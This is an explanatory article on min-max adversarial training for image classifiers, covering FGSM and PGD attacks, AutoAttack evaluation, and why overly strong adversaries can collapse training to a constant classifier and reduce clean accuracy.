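# Min-max adversarial training: why too strong an adversary can collapse learning, and what robustness costs in accuracy

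## The min-max problem, and what collapse means

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool by training them on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within set limits, to cause errors. Interest in the method began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks that classify images very well will misclassify some of them after changes that no person would notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image network, classified a photograph by shifting each pixel by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Training on them has outlasted most other proposed defences, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe it as the de facto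 approach.

Adversarial training has two well-known problems. If the altered inputs are too hard, training can produce a model that gives the same output for every input. When training succeeds, the model usually classifies unaltered inputs less accurately than a normally trained model. Researchers disagree about what causes the first problem and whether weaker alterations would fix it. They also disagree about whether the second is avoidable.

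### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, returns a score for each of K classes, and picks the class with the highest score. For training, the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. A loss function then measures how bad the output is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 at p = 0.99, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 4.6 at p = 0.01. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters θ (the weights of the network) in small steps, each of which should lower the average loss on a batch of training examples.

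The adversary in adversarial training is a search procedure that can add any alteration δ from an allowed set S to the input. For images, S usually contains every alteration that changes no pixel value by more than ε, the adversary's budget. On pixel values that run from 0 to 1, common budgets are 0.3 for black-and-white digits and 8/255, about 0.03, for colour photographs.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack and budget are stated, since a weaker attack or a smaller budget will make any model look better.

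Training on random noise of the same size takes less computation than training on adversarial examples, but it gave almost no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it as a control on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. Networks trained on two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, while a network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. The effects of random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out. Harmful changes all push the output the same way, and finding them takes a search.

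### The min-max problem

Training against the worst allowed alteration gives a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct class of x, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed alteration that raises the loss on x most. The outer minimisation searches for the parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put this formula at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They point out that if the loss is small for the worst alteration in S, it is small for every alteration in S, so no attack within S can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

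Choosing whatever does best in the worst case is an older idea than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace it back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) set out the min-max problem for neural networks in general two years before Mądry's group did. It notes that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the objective is the number of training examples on which the adversary can force an error, which is what one really wants to minimise. But this count does not respond to tiny changes in the weights, so gradient methods need a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead. That substitution affects what "strong" means.

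For a linear classifier with two classes the inner problem has an exact answer, which Goodfellow and colleagues worked out. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the score be w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The worst alteration moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score in favour of the correct class then drops by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss is

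ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁))

Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.3. The clean score is 1.5. The adversary moves x to (0.7, 0.8), which lowers the score to 0.6 and raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.44. The drop in the score is modest with only two input values, but with n values and an average absolute weight of m it is εmn, which grows with the size of the input. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so changes that are invisible in each pixel can add up to a large change in the output.

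### One step of training

Neural networks are not linear, and no formula gives the worst alteration. Goodfellow and colleagues got round this by treating the loss as if it were linear close to x. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

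This costs a single gradient. If the loss surface bends within the budget, though, one long step can land somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each. (Despite the name it climbs, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) Mądry and colleagues used it to train on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. One training step runs like this:

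1. Take a batch of images with their labels. For each image x, choose a random starting point x′ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′ with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget: any pixel that is now more than 8/255 away from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
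4. Hold the final x′ fixed, keep the original label, compute the gradient of the loss at x′ with respect to the weights θ, and take an ordinary step downhill.

The projection is needed because seven steps of 2/255 could otherwise move a pixel 14/255 from its starting value. The attack requires seven gradients and the update requires one more, so a training run takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

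The procedure above trains only on the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues instead gave equal weight to the losses on the clean and altered images.

### Why the update seems legitimate

The worst alteration depends on the weights, so a small change in θ may make a different x′ the worst. The update in step 4 doesn't account for this and treats x′ as if it were ordinary data.

What seems to license the shortcut is a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967, in a book on the allocation of weapons. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. Suppose that S is compact (for the sets in question, closed and bounded), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction, and its slope in the direction h is the largest value of h·∇θg(θ, δ) among the alterations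 δ that attain the maximum. If a single alteration δ⋆ attains it, φ is differentiable at θ, and

∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ⋆)

So the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst input. The adversary can readjust after the weights move, but for a small move, the extra loss from readjusting is negligible compared with the change the gradient already captures. In the linear example, differentiating the formula containing ‖w‖₁ with respect to the weights gives the same gradient as the plain logistic loss at (0.7, 0.8).

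Huang and colleagues proved a version of the rule for their own method, and Mądry and colleagues based theirs on Danskin's theorem. The theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that a step along this gradient can even raise the worst-case loss.

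### What the method achieved in 2017

Before Mądry and colleagues' paper, there was good reason to doubt that the inner search could work. A neural network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and a gradient search might stop at a poor one. The group tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different alterations, about as far apart as random points would be, but with nearly the same loss. From this the group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other such attacks.

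On MNIST they used a small convolutional network, a budget of 0.3, and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the network reached 99.2% clean accuracy, but FGSM alone cut its accuracy to 6.4%. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 98.8%, and its robust accuracy under the strongest attack they ran was 89.3%. On CIFAR-10 they used a residual network (a standard deep image architecture) with layers ten times the usual width. Ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy.

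These figures are from 2017, and later methods have improved on them, but they still illustrate the tradeoff. Adversarial training barely reduced clean accuracy on the digits. It reduced clean accuracy on the photographs by about eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

### AutoAttack

An attack that fails to find a harmful alteration does not prove that none exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, and sometimes a very loose one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD in particular can mislead. The first is that its fixed step size may not suit the model under test. The second is its use of the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant changes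 none of its decisions, but it moves the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better. Apparent robustness that comes from uninformative gradients is called gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers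 from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the reduction was more than 10%.

AutoAttack has since become the common way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defences by 2022, reports each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). However, AutoAttack still searches for only a limited number of steps. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of its component attacks on 88 CIFAR-10 images well past the default number of steps, and found that the default often stops them too early.

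### What a "strong" adversary is

Much of the argument over whether to weaken the adversary depends on what "strong" means, and the word has several meanings. An adversary can be strong because its budget, ε, is large. Raising ε enlarges S, the set over which the maximum is taken, so the worst-case loss for any given model either stays the same or rises. This changes the task, because the model must now give the right answer over a wider region around every training input, whatever algorithm searches that region. The effect of the budget is clear in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which kept its accuracy at every budget up to 0.3, the value used in training, and lost it sharply soon above that.

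An adversary can also be made stronger without changing its budget, by searching more thoroughly. The task stays the same, but the attack comes nearer to the true maximum. The same MNIST network, at the same ε, scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 different starting points. Extra steps have diminishing returns, and Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of steps because the loss tends to level off after a few.

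An adversary can also be stronger in the sense that the model misclassifies its examples more confidently, even with the same budget. Suppose that two alterations within the budget both cause an error, but one leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.4 and the other leaves it with 0.001. The losses are 0.92 and 6.9. An adversary that maximises the loss will choose the second, so the outer step trains the model on an input that it gets badly wrong. An adversary that stops as soon as the decision changes may well return the first.

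Because cross-entropy is only a substitute for the count of errors, a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a simple example with two alterations. The first spreads the probability almost evenly over all K classes and leaves the correct class barely ahead, at just over 1/K. The second divides the probability between two classes and leaves the correct one barely behind, at just under 0.5, which is an error. With ten classes, the first has a loss of about 2.30 and the second only about 0.69. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy will therefore pick the first, which the model still classifies correctly, and miss the error.

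### What collapse is

Training collapses when it ends in a constant classifier, a model whose output does not depend on the input. A collapsed model typically spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. The term "constant classifier" comes from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020), where some runs at large budgets ended in one. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks also ended up predicting a single class for every input.

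Such a model has chance accuracy, which is 1/K on K equally common classes and 10% on CIFAR-10. It ignores the input, so no attack can change its output. The model is therefore perfectly robust in a narrow sense, and its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

Its loss is just as easy to recognise. Suppose the model returns the same probabilities q₁, …, q_K for every input. On balanced classes its average loss is −(1/K) times the sum of ln qᵢ, and this is smallest when every qᵢ equals 1/K. The loss is then −ln(1/K) = ln K, or 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. Any other constant output costs more. A ten-class model that always gives 0.9 to the same class and splits the rest evenly has an average loss of about 4.1, so as long as training can still adjust the constant it will drift towards the even spread. On a training log, collapse on ten balanced classes therefore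 shows up as a loss that sits at 2.30 and stays there whether the attack is on or off. (If some classes are more common than others, the best constant output follows their frequencies. The loss then settles somewhat below ln K, and chance accuracy is the share of the commonest class.)

A loss near 2.30 early in training is weaker evidence of collapse, because a freshly initialised network often has nearly uniform outputs too. Liu and colleagues describe an initial plateau on which the weights have hardly moved and performance has not improved, so a run on this plateau may only be slow to start. To call it collapse, one needs to know that the loss is still at ln K when training ends and that the outputs are the same for different inputs.

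Some other failures have names that are easy to confuse with this one. In catastrophic overfitting, which can occur during training on one-step attacks such as FGSM, robust accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to near zero while the model still classifies clean inputs well. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy falls on test inputs late in training while it is still rising on training inputs, and the model stays well above chance. In research on generative models, "model collapse" means the degradation of models trained on data generated by earlier models, and it involves no adversary.

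## The case that collapse is the best answer to an impossible demand

One explanation of collapse is that the adversary's budget is so large that no model within reach does better than a constant one, so training that works correctly ends at a constant model. If this is right, a better learning rate or a longer run would not prevent collapse.

### The ceiling at ln K

A classifier that always gives K classes the same probability has a loss of ln K, whatever the adversary does. Setting the last layer of almost any network to zero produces this classifier, so the solution of the min-max problem never has a loss above ln K. If the adversary can drive the average loss of every other reachable model above ln K, this uniform classifier is the solution.

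Cross-entropy helps the adversary here because it has no upper limit. If a two-class model under attack gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 89% of inputs and 0.001 on the other 11%, its average loss is 0.77. That is worse than the 0.69 of a constant model, although the model is right far more often. The model can fix this without becoming constant by multiplying all its scores by a small positive number, which keeps every decision the same and reduces the loss on its errors.

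For two classes, a simple test shows whether such scaling is enough. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class on the worst altered input, and m is the average margin over the data. When the scores are small, the average loss is close to ln 2 − m/2. So if m is positive, a model scaled down far enough beats the constant, and otherwise no amount of scaling will. The model above passes, with m = 3.3. Collapse is the best answer only when no reachable setting of the weights gives a positive m.

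Training on the count of errors would behave differently, because small changes in the weights don't change that count. All models that the adversary can defeat on every input have the same worst-case error of 100%. The constant classifier has a lower error, but training has no gradient to follow towards it. Cross-entropy does give these models a gradient, and for a model with negative m, shrinking the scores towards zero lowers the loss.

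### When no classifier can beat the constant

At a large enough budget, a constant prediction is optimal for any kind of model. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Whatever probabilities a model gives for the grey image, their average loss over K equally common classes is at least ln K, so the adversary can always force at least this loss by turning every image grey.

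Ordinary budgets are far smaller than 0.5, so the adversary can turn only some pairs of images into the same input. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) worked out the lowest loss that any function could achieve on a given two-class data set under attack in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*. They link two images of different classes whenever the adversary can make them identical. The probabilities of the two classes at that shared input add up to 1, so the model cannot be confident and right about both images. Their algorithm starts from the constant answer and looks for a proof that no other answer has a lower loss. If there is no such proof, it splits the images into groups and repeats the search in each.

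When the two classes have equal numbers of images, Bhagoji and colleagues' formula implies that the constant is optimal only if every image can be paired with a different conflicting image from the other class. Otherwise, some function does better by being confident where conflicts are few.

The bound was computed for 5,000 training images from each of two classes, for several data sets. The alteration was limited by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The lowest achievable loss stayed at zero up to a length of about 3 for the MNIST digits 3 and 7, and about 4 for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives a length of about 3.5, so for that pair of classes, some function fits the training images perfectly even when the adversary has twice the usual budget of 8/255.

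This rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which a budget of 8/255 or 16/255 makes the training labels for those two classes logically incompatible. The function may still fail on new images, as Bhagoji and colleagues warn, and a network of practical size may be unable to represent it. The bound also rises with more images, because more of them conflict.

Partial conflict did not produce collapse in their experiments either. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the lowest possible loss at a length of 5.0 was 0.40. With ordinary adversarial training, an 18-layer residual network reached 0.45 and a 101-layer one reached 0.42, both well below the constant predictor's 0.69. On CIFAR-10, the networks' losses were much further above the lowest possible loss, even at moderate budgets, so something other than conflict between training images was raising them.

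### A model with one parameter

Liu and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. There is one input, x = 1, and one parameter, θ. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), so the model should make θ negative. An adversary who can shift x by up to ε raises the loss to

log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|))

At θ = 0 the model ignores its input, and the loss is 0.69 for every ε. At θ = −2 with ε = 0.6, the exponent is −2 + 1.2 = −0.8 and the loss is 0.37, lower than at θ = 0. With ε = 1.2, the exponent is −2 + 2.4 = 0.4 and the loss is 0.91, higher than at θ = 0.

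Gradient descent moves θ in the direction this comparison favors. For negative θ, the exponent is (1 − ε)θ, and the slope of the loss is (1 − ε) times the probability the model gives the wrong class. At θ = −2 and ε = 0.6, the slope is 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.12. With a step size of 1, gradient descent moves θ from −2 to −2.12, away from zero. At ε = 1.2, the slope is −0.2 × 0.60, or about −0.12, and the same step size moves θ to −1.88, towards zero. If θ starts positive, descent pushes it towards zero at either budget.

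The behaviour changes at ε = 1, where the adversary can move x to 0. No θ can then have a worst-case loss below 0.69, because θ × 0 is always 0. Beyond ε = 1, the adversary can reverse the sign of the input, so the worst-case loss rises the further θ is from 0. Training that ends at θ = 0 when ε = 1.2 has therefore found the true minimum.

### Linear classifiers

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. The weights W consist of one vector per class, and each class's score is the product of its vector with the input. They define T as the set of all W for which no multiple γW has a lower worst-case loss than γ = 0. Their Theorem 1 states that T never shrinks as the adversary's budget ε grows, and contains every W once ε is large enough. At that point no linear classifier has a lower worst-case loss than W = 0, and training yields a constant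 classifier.

T cannot shrink as the budget grows, because the loss at γ = 0 is always ln K, while a larger budget can only raise the loss elsewhere. A direction that cannot bring the loss below ln K at one budget will therefore fail to do so at every larger one. For the other half of the theorem, Liu and colleagues alter the input along the difference between two classes' weight vectors and show that this pushes the loss above ln K when ε is large enough. The threshold they derive depends on W, which is awkward for a claim about all W at once. A shorter argument avoids this dependence. Once ε is at least as large as the input, the adversary can reach the all-zero input, where every linear classifier without a constant term gives all classes a score of zero and has a loss of ln K.

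For images, an ε as large as the input means one as large as the brightest pixel, which is close to 1. Linear classifiers can collapse at a much smaller ε. Let d be half the difference between the average images of two equally common classes. A linear classifier with weights w has an average worst-case margin of w·d − ε‖w‖₁, which can be positive only if ε is smaller than the largest entry of d in absolute value. So if the average images of two digits differ by at most 0.5 at every pixel, the best linear classifier is the constant one whenever ε is 0.25 or more, even if a more flexible model could separate the digits easily.

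The theorem does not carry over to deep networks, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The worst-case loss of a linear classifier is convex in the weights, so if no small change to the weights lowers the loss at W = 0, then W = 0 is a global minimum. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so better weights can exist far from a point where no small change helps. A network with several layers and all weights at zero has no useful gradient even without an adversary. Some of Liu and colleagues' deep networks did become constant at large budgets, but the theorem does not establish whether better weights existed for them. Small early gradients, or a layer in which every unit has stopped responding to the input, would also produce a constant network.

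### Networks that are too small

The demand might also be impossible because the chosen model is too simple to represent a robust classifier, even if the data allow one. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points that a straight line can separate. If the adversary can move each point anywhere within a square around it, the line may cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend, and a linear model cannot produce one.

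"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests the effect of network size on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. Each larger network had twice as many filters and units as the one before. Networks of each size were trained separately on unmodified images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. Under PGD training, the smallest networks learned to predict one fixed class for every image, although training on unmodified images made them accurate. The larger networks learned the digits under PGD training, and the loss on adversarial examples fell as size increased.

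A residual network of ordinary width, also trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255, reached 79.4% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 87.3% for the wide network. Neither collapsed, but the smaller network lost more accuracy on these images.

Mądry and colleagues conclude that a small network has to sacrifice performance on natural images to gain any robustness. On MNIST, larger networks trained successfully with the budget of 0.3, so it was not impossible for the data. The small networks also had enough capacity for the ordinary task. But the experiment shows only that PGD training from random weights didn't find weights for the small networks that beat a constant prediction, not that none exist. Researchers have since obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones, which makes it harder to read the result as proof of an impossible demand.

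### Altered images that change class

The min-max problem keeps the original label on every altered image, which makes sense only if the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a test digit, searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the digit towards it as far as the budget permitted. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

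At a budget of 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%. So even at 0.3, the training objective sometimes requires an answer that most people would call wrong.

Networks do meet such a demand. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of their automatically altered digits. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of these digits and 12% of those altered by hand, so it had become robust to changes that should have changed its label.

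Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen. A digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 creates a contradiction in training only if the data also contain a similar digit with the other label. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the set may contain no such digit. The data also contain features that predict the label and survive a large budget but aren't what people look at. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image predicts fairly well whether the digit is an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that the adversary could also rotate and shift, robustness at large budgets became harder to achieve, as one would expect if a fuller data set exposed the contradiction.

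Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, apply the label argument to CIFAR-10. They treat a budget of 8/255 as imperceptible, but at 16/255 some altered images start to look like a different class. In one of their examples, an altered frog partly resembles a deer but is still labelled a frog in training. They argue that this conflict causes the large drop in clean accuracy at 16/255. The table shows their results for PGD training and two variants. TRADES trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when the outputs on clean and altered images differ, and AWP also trains against small harmful changes to the weights. The last column uses GAMA, a strong gradient attack. All figures are percentages.

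| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |

For PGD training, the larger budget raised robust accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points and lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. TRADES and AWP got worse on every measure, including robustness at the budget they had trained on. A clean accuracy of 65% is still far above the 10% of a constant classifier, so none of these runs is a collapse. The results show that a larger budget is harmful, but it would make the task harder even if no image ever changed class, so the table alone can't separate the effect of class changes from that of a harder task.

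### Oracle-aligned training

Addepalli and colleagues' remedy is to stop demanding the original label on images that have changed class. They call the label that a person would give the oracle label, and their method oracle-aligned adversarial training. Asking people to label every altered image during training would be far too slow, so the method uses two substitutes. With a final budget of 16/255, it works like this:

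1. Start at a quarter of the final budget and raise it gradually. Up to 12/255, use ordinary attacks and train the network to give similar outputs on clean and altered images.
2. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of update. For one of them, run PGD with a reference budget of at least 16/255. Large alterations that fool a robust network tend to look like the class it now predicts, so use the network's own output on the result as a stand-in for a person's judgement.
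3. Shrink that alteration until it fits the current budget. Train the network's output on this milder image towards a weighted average of its outputs on the clean image and on the strongly altered one. A frog that has begun to look like a deer can then receive some probability of being a deer.
4. For the other kind of update, search for an alteration that raises the loss while keeping the image's appearance. The search maximises cross-entropy minus a multiple of LPIPS, a distance between images that a neural network computes from its internal features and that matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. Train the output on this image towards the output on the clean one.

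Every update also includes the ordinary loss on the clean image. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual network for computing LPIPS could not distinguish alterations that change the class from those that don't, but an adversarially trained network could. They therefore compute LPIPS using a running average of the weights of the network they are training.

An 18-layer network trained this way had 80.24% clean accuracy and 50.88% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255. The best version of AWP they could find had 80.47% clean accuracy and 49.87% against AutoAttack. At 16/255 they mainly used attacks that don't rely on gradients, because gradient attacks on a robust network often change the true class. Against the gradient-free attacks, their network had 29.56% accuracy and AWP had 27.20%. The advantage was larger with a wider network, where their method had 35.31% and AWP had 30.87%.

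These are real gains, but a further test by Addepalli and colleagues suggests that label conflict explains only a small part of the original damage. They switched off both substitutes, so that the network had to keep its clean prediction everywhere within the budget, and left the rest of the recipe alone. Clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%. That is a loss of about three points, whereas plain PGD training at 16/255 had ended about fifteen points lower than the full method. Most of the difference must come from other parts of the recipe, such as the gradual rise in the budget, the loss on clean images or the perturbation of the weights. (Robust accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 actually rose by about two points without the substitutes, as one would expect from a stricter demand.)

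### Budgets fitted to human perception

If a large budget allows changes that alter an image's true class, researchers could choose a smaller one based on what people can perceive, but they mostly follow convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on more efficient adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its data sets because earlier work did. It reduces the budget to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label.

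Even for colour photographs, 8/255 may not meet this standard. In human trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people were poor at spotting alterations made with small budgets and much better with large ones. The paper concludes that images altered by 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It cautions that a low distance doesn't prove that a person would miss the change.

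A training label becomes wrong only if people see a different object in the altered image, not if they merely notice the tampering. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines attacks within 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image. Some of the attacks that fooled the classifier also changed what people saw, for instance from a sea to a mountain. If this is common, some of the errors that benchmarks count at 8/255 are reasonable answers. The note reports that it happened "not infrequently", which is hard to compare with the counts that Tramèr and colleagues obtained for MNIST.

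A single number may be the wrong kind of limit. Addepalli and colleagues observed that low-contrast images can change class at budgets that leave high-contrast images recognisable, so the right ε varies from image to image. It also varies with the direction of the change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives an example of two alterations of the same size to the same image, only one of which changes the true label. Any single budget allows either both alterations or neither.

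A model can also keep its original, confident prediction after very large alterations to an input. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies these alterations and calls it an open question whether robustness to small alterations carries over to them. The behaviour resembles the excessive robustness that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, which became worse with training on larger perturbation budgets.

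A perfect budget would allow exactly the alterations that preserve the true class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one could classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, without training a network.

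## The case that a good solution exists but training does not reach it

A network can also become constant when weights that withstand the adversary exist but gradient descent never finds them. In that case, different starting weights or a better update rule could prevent collapse without reducing the adversary's final budget.

MNIST at a budget of 0.4 is a good test case because robust classifiers for it certainly exist. Tramèr and colleagues' network, for example, has a guaranteed accuracy of at least 87%. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.4 cannot move a pixel from 0 or 1 past 0.5. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes most of the attack, and an ordinary classifier can then label the rounded image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) proves a matching result for an idealised two-class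 data set in which every pixel is exactly 0 or 1. The best possible accuracy under attack equals the best possible clean accuracy at every budget below 0.5, and drops to chance at 0.5.

Training did not get near this limit. When Shaeiri and colleagues ran PGD training on MNIST from random weights, the loss on altered training images failed to fall at budgets above about 0.35. A shortage of data can't explain this, because the loss was measured on the training set. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, random initialisation or PGD settings made little difference.

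However, 0.35 is not a fixed limit for random starts. Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST from random weights at a constant budget of 0.4. They used Adam, as Shaeiri's group did, but with a tenth of that group's main learning rate. Their network misclassified about 9% of test digits under the attack used in training, and about 20% under a gradient-free attack. The two groups got very different results at the same budget on the same data, which is some evidence that the search matters.

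### Small gradients near the start

A freshly initialised network is already almost a constant classifier. Liu and colleagues averaged the loss over ten random initialisations on CIFAR-10 and got 2.3034 on clean images and 2.3071 under attack at 8/255. A uniform constant classifier has a loss of 2.3026. Training therefore starts close to the constant solution and has to move away from it.

Liu and colleagues tracked an 18-layer residual network through its first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets, recording the size of the gradient, the robust error on the training set and the distance of the weights from their starting values. With a small budget, the weights moved away from their starting values and the robust error fell quickly, while with a large budget the gradients were smaller and the weights stayed near the start. A smaller network on MNIST behaved the same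 way over its first 500 updates.

The comparison of robust errors is not quite fair, because each run faced attacks at its own budget. One would also expect small early gradients if no good solution existed. A larger budget lowers the average margin under attack, which reduces the immediate gain from leaving a near-constant model, whether or not good weights exist further away. But training at a constant 8/255 did eventually leave the plateau, and the same kind of network finished with a clean error of about 19%. This is evidence that a good solution exists, and that the plateau only delays training on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

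### Dead layers

In some networks the delay becomes permanent. Many image networks are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Liu and colleagues describe how adversarial training can switch these units off until the whole network is constant:

1. While a unit's total is positive, a small alteration of the image changes the unit's output, and the adversary can use this to raise the loss. While the total is well below zero, a small alteration has no effect.
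2. Training against the adversary therefore favours weights that keep units inactive. Earlier work had already found that adversarially trained networks have fewer active units.
3. An inactive unit passes back no gradient. If it is inactive on every training image, its weights stop changing, and the unit is dead.
4. If every unit in a layer is dead, no gradient reaches the layers below, so they stop learning too. The layers above receive the same zeros whatever the image is, and the network's output is constant.
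5. The layers above can still adjust that constant, so the loss drifts to ln K.

The gradient of the loss cannot revive the layer after that, however good the weights elsewhere may be.

Narrow networks are the most vulnerable, because a layer blocks the signal only if all its units die. Suppose each unit dies independently with probability one half. A layer of four units would then die completely one time in 16, and a layer of 64 units less than once in 10¹⁹. Real units don't die independently, but adding units still makes a complete shutdown less likely. Residual networks have some extra protection, since their shortcuts carry the signal around most layers.

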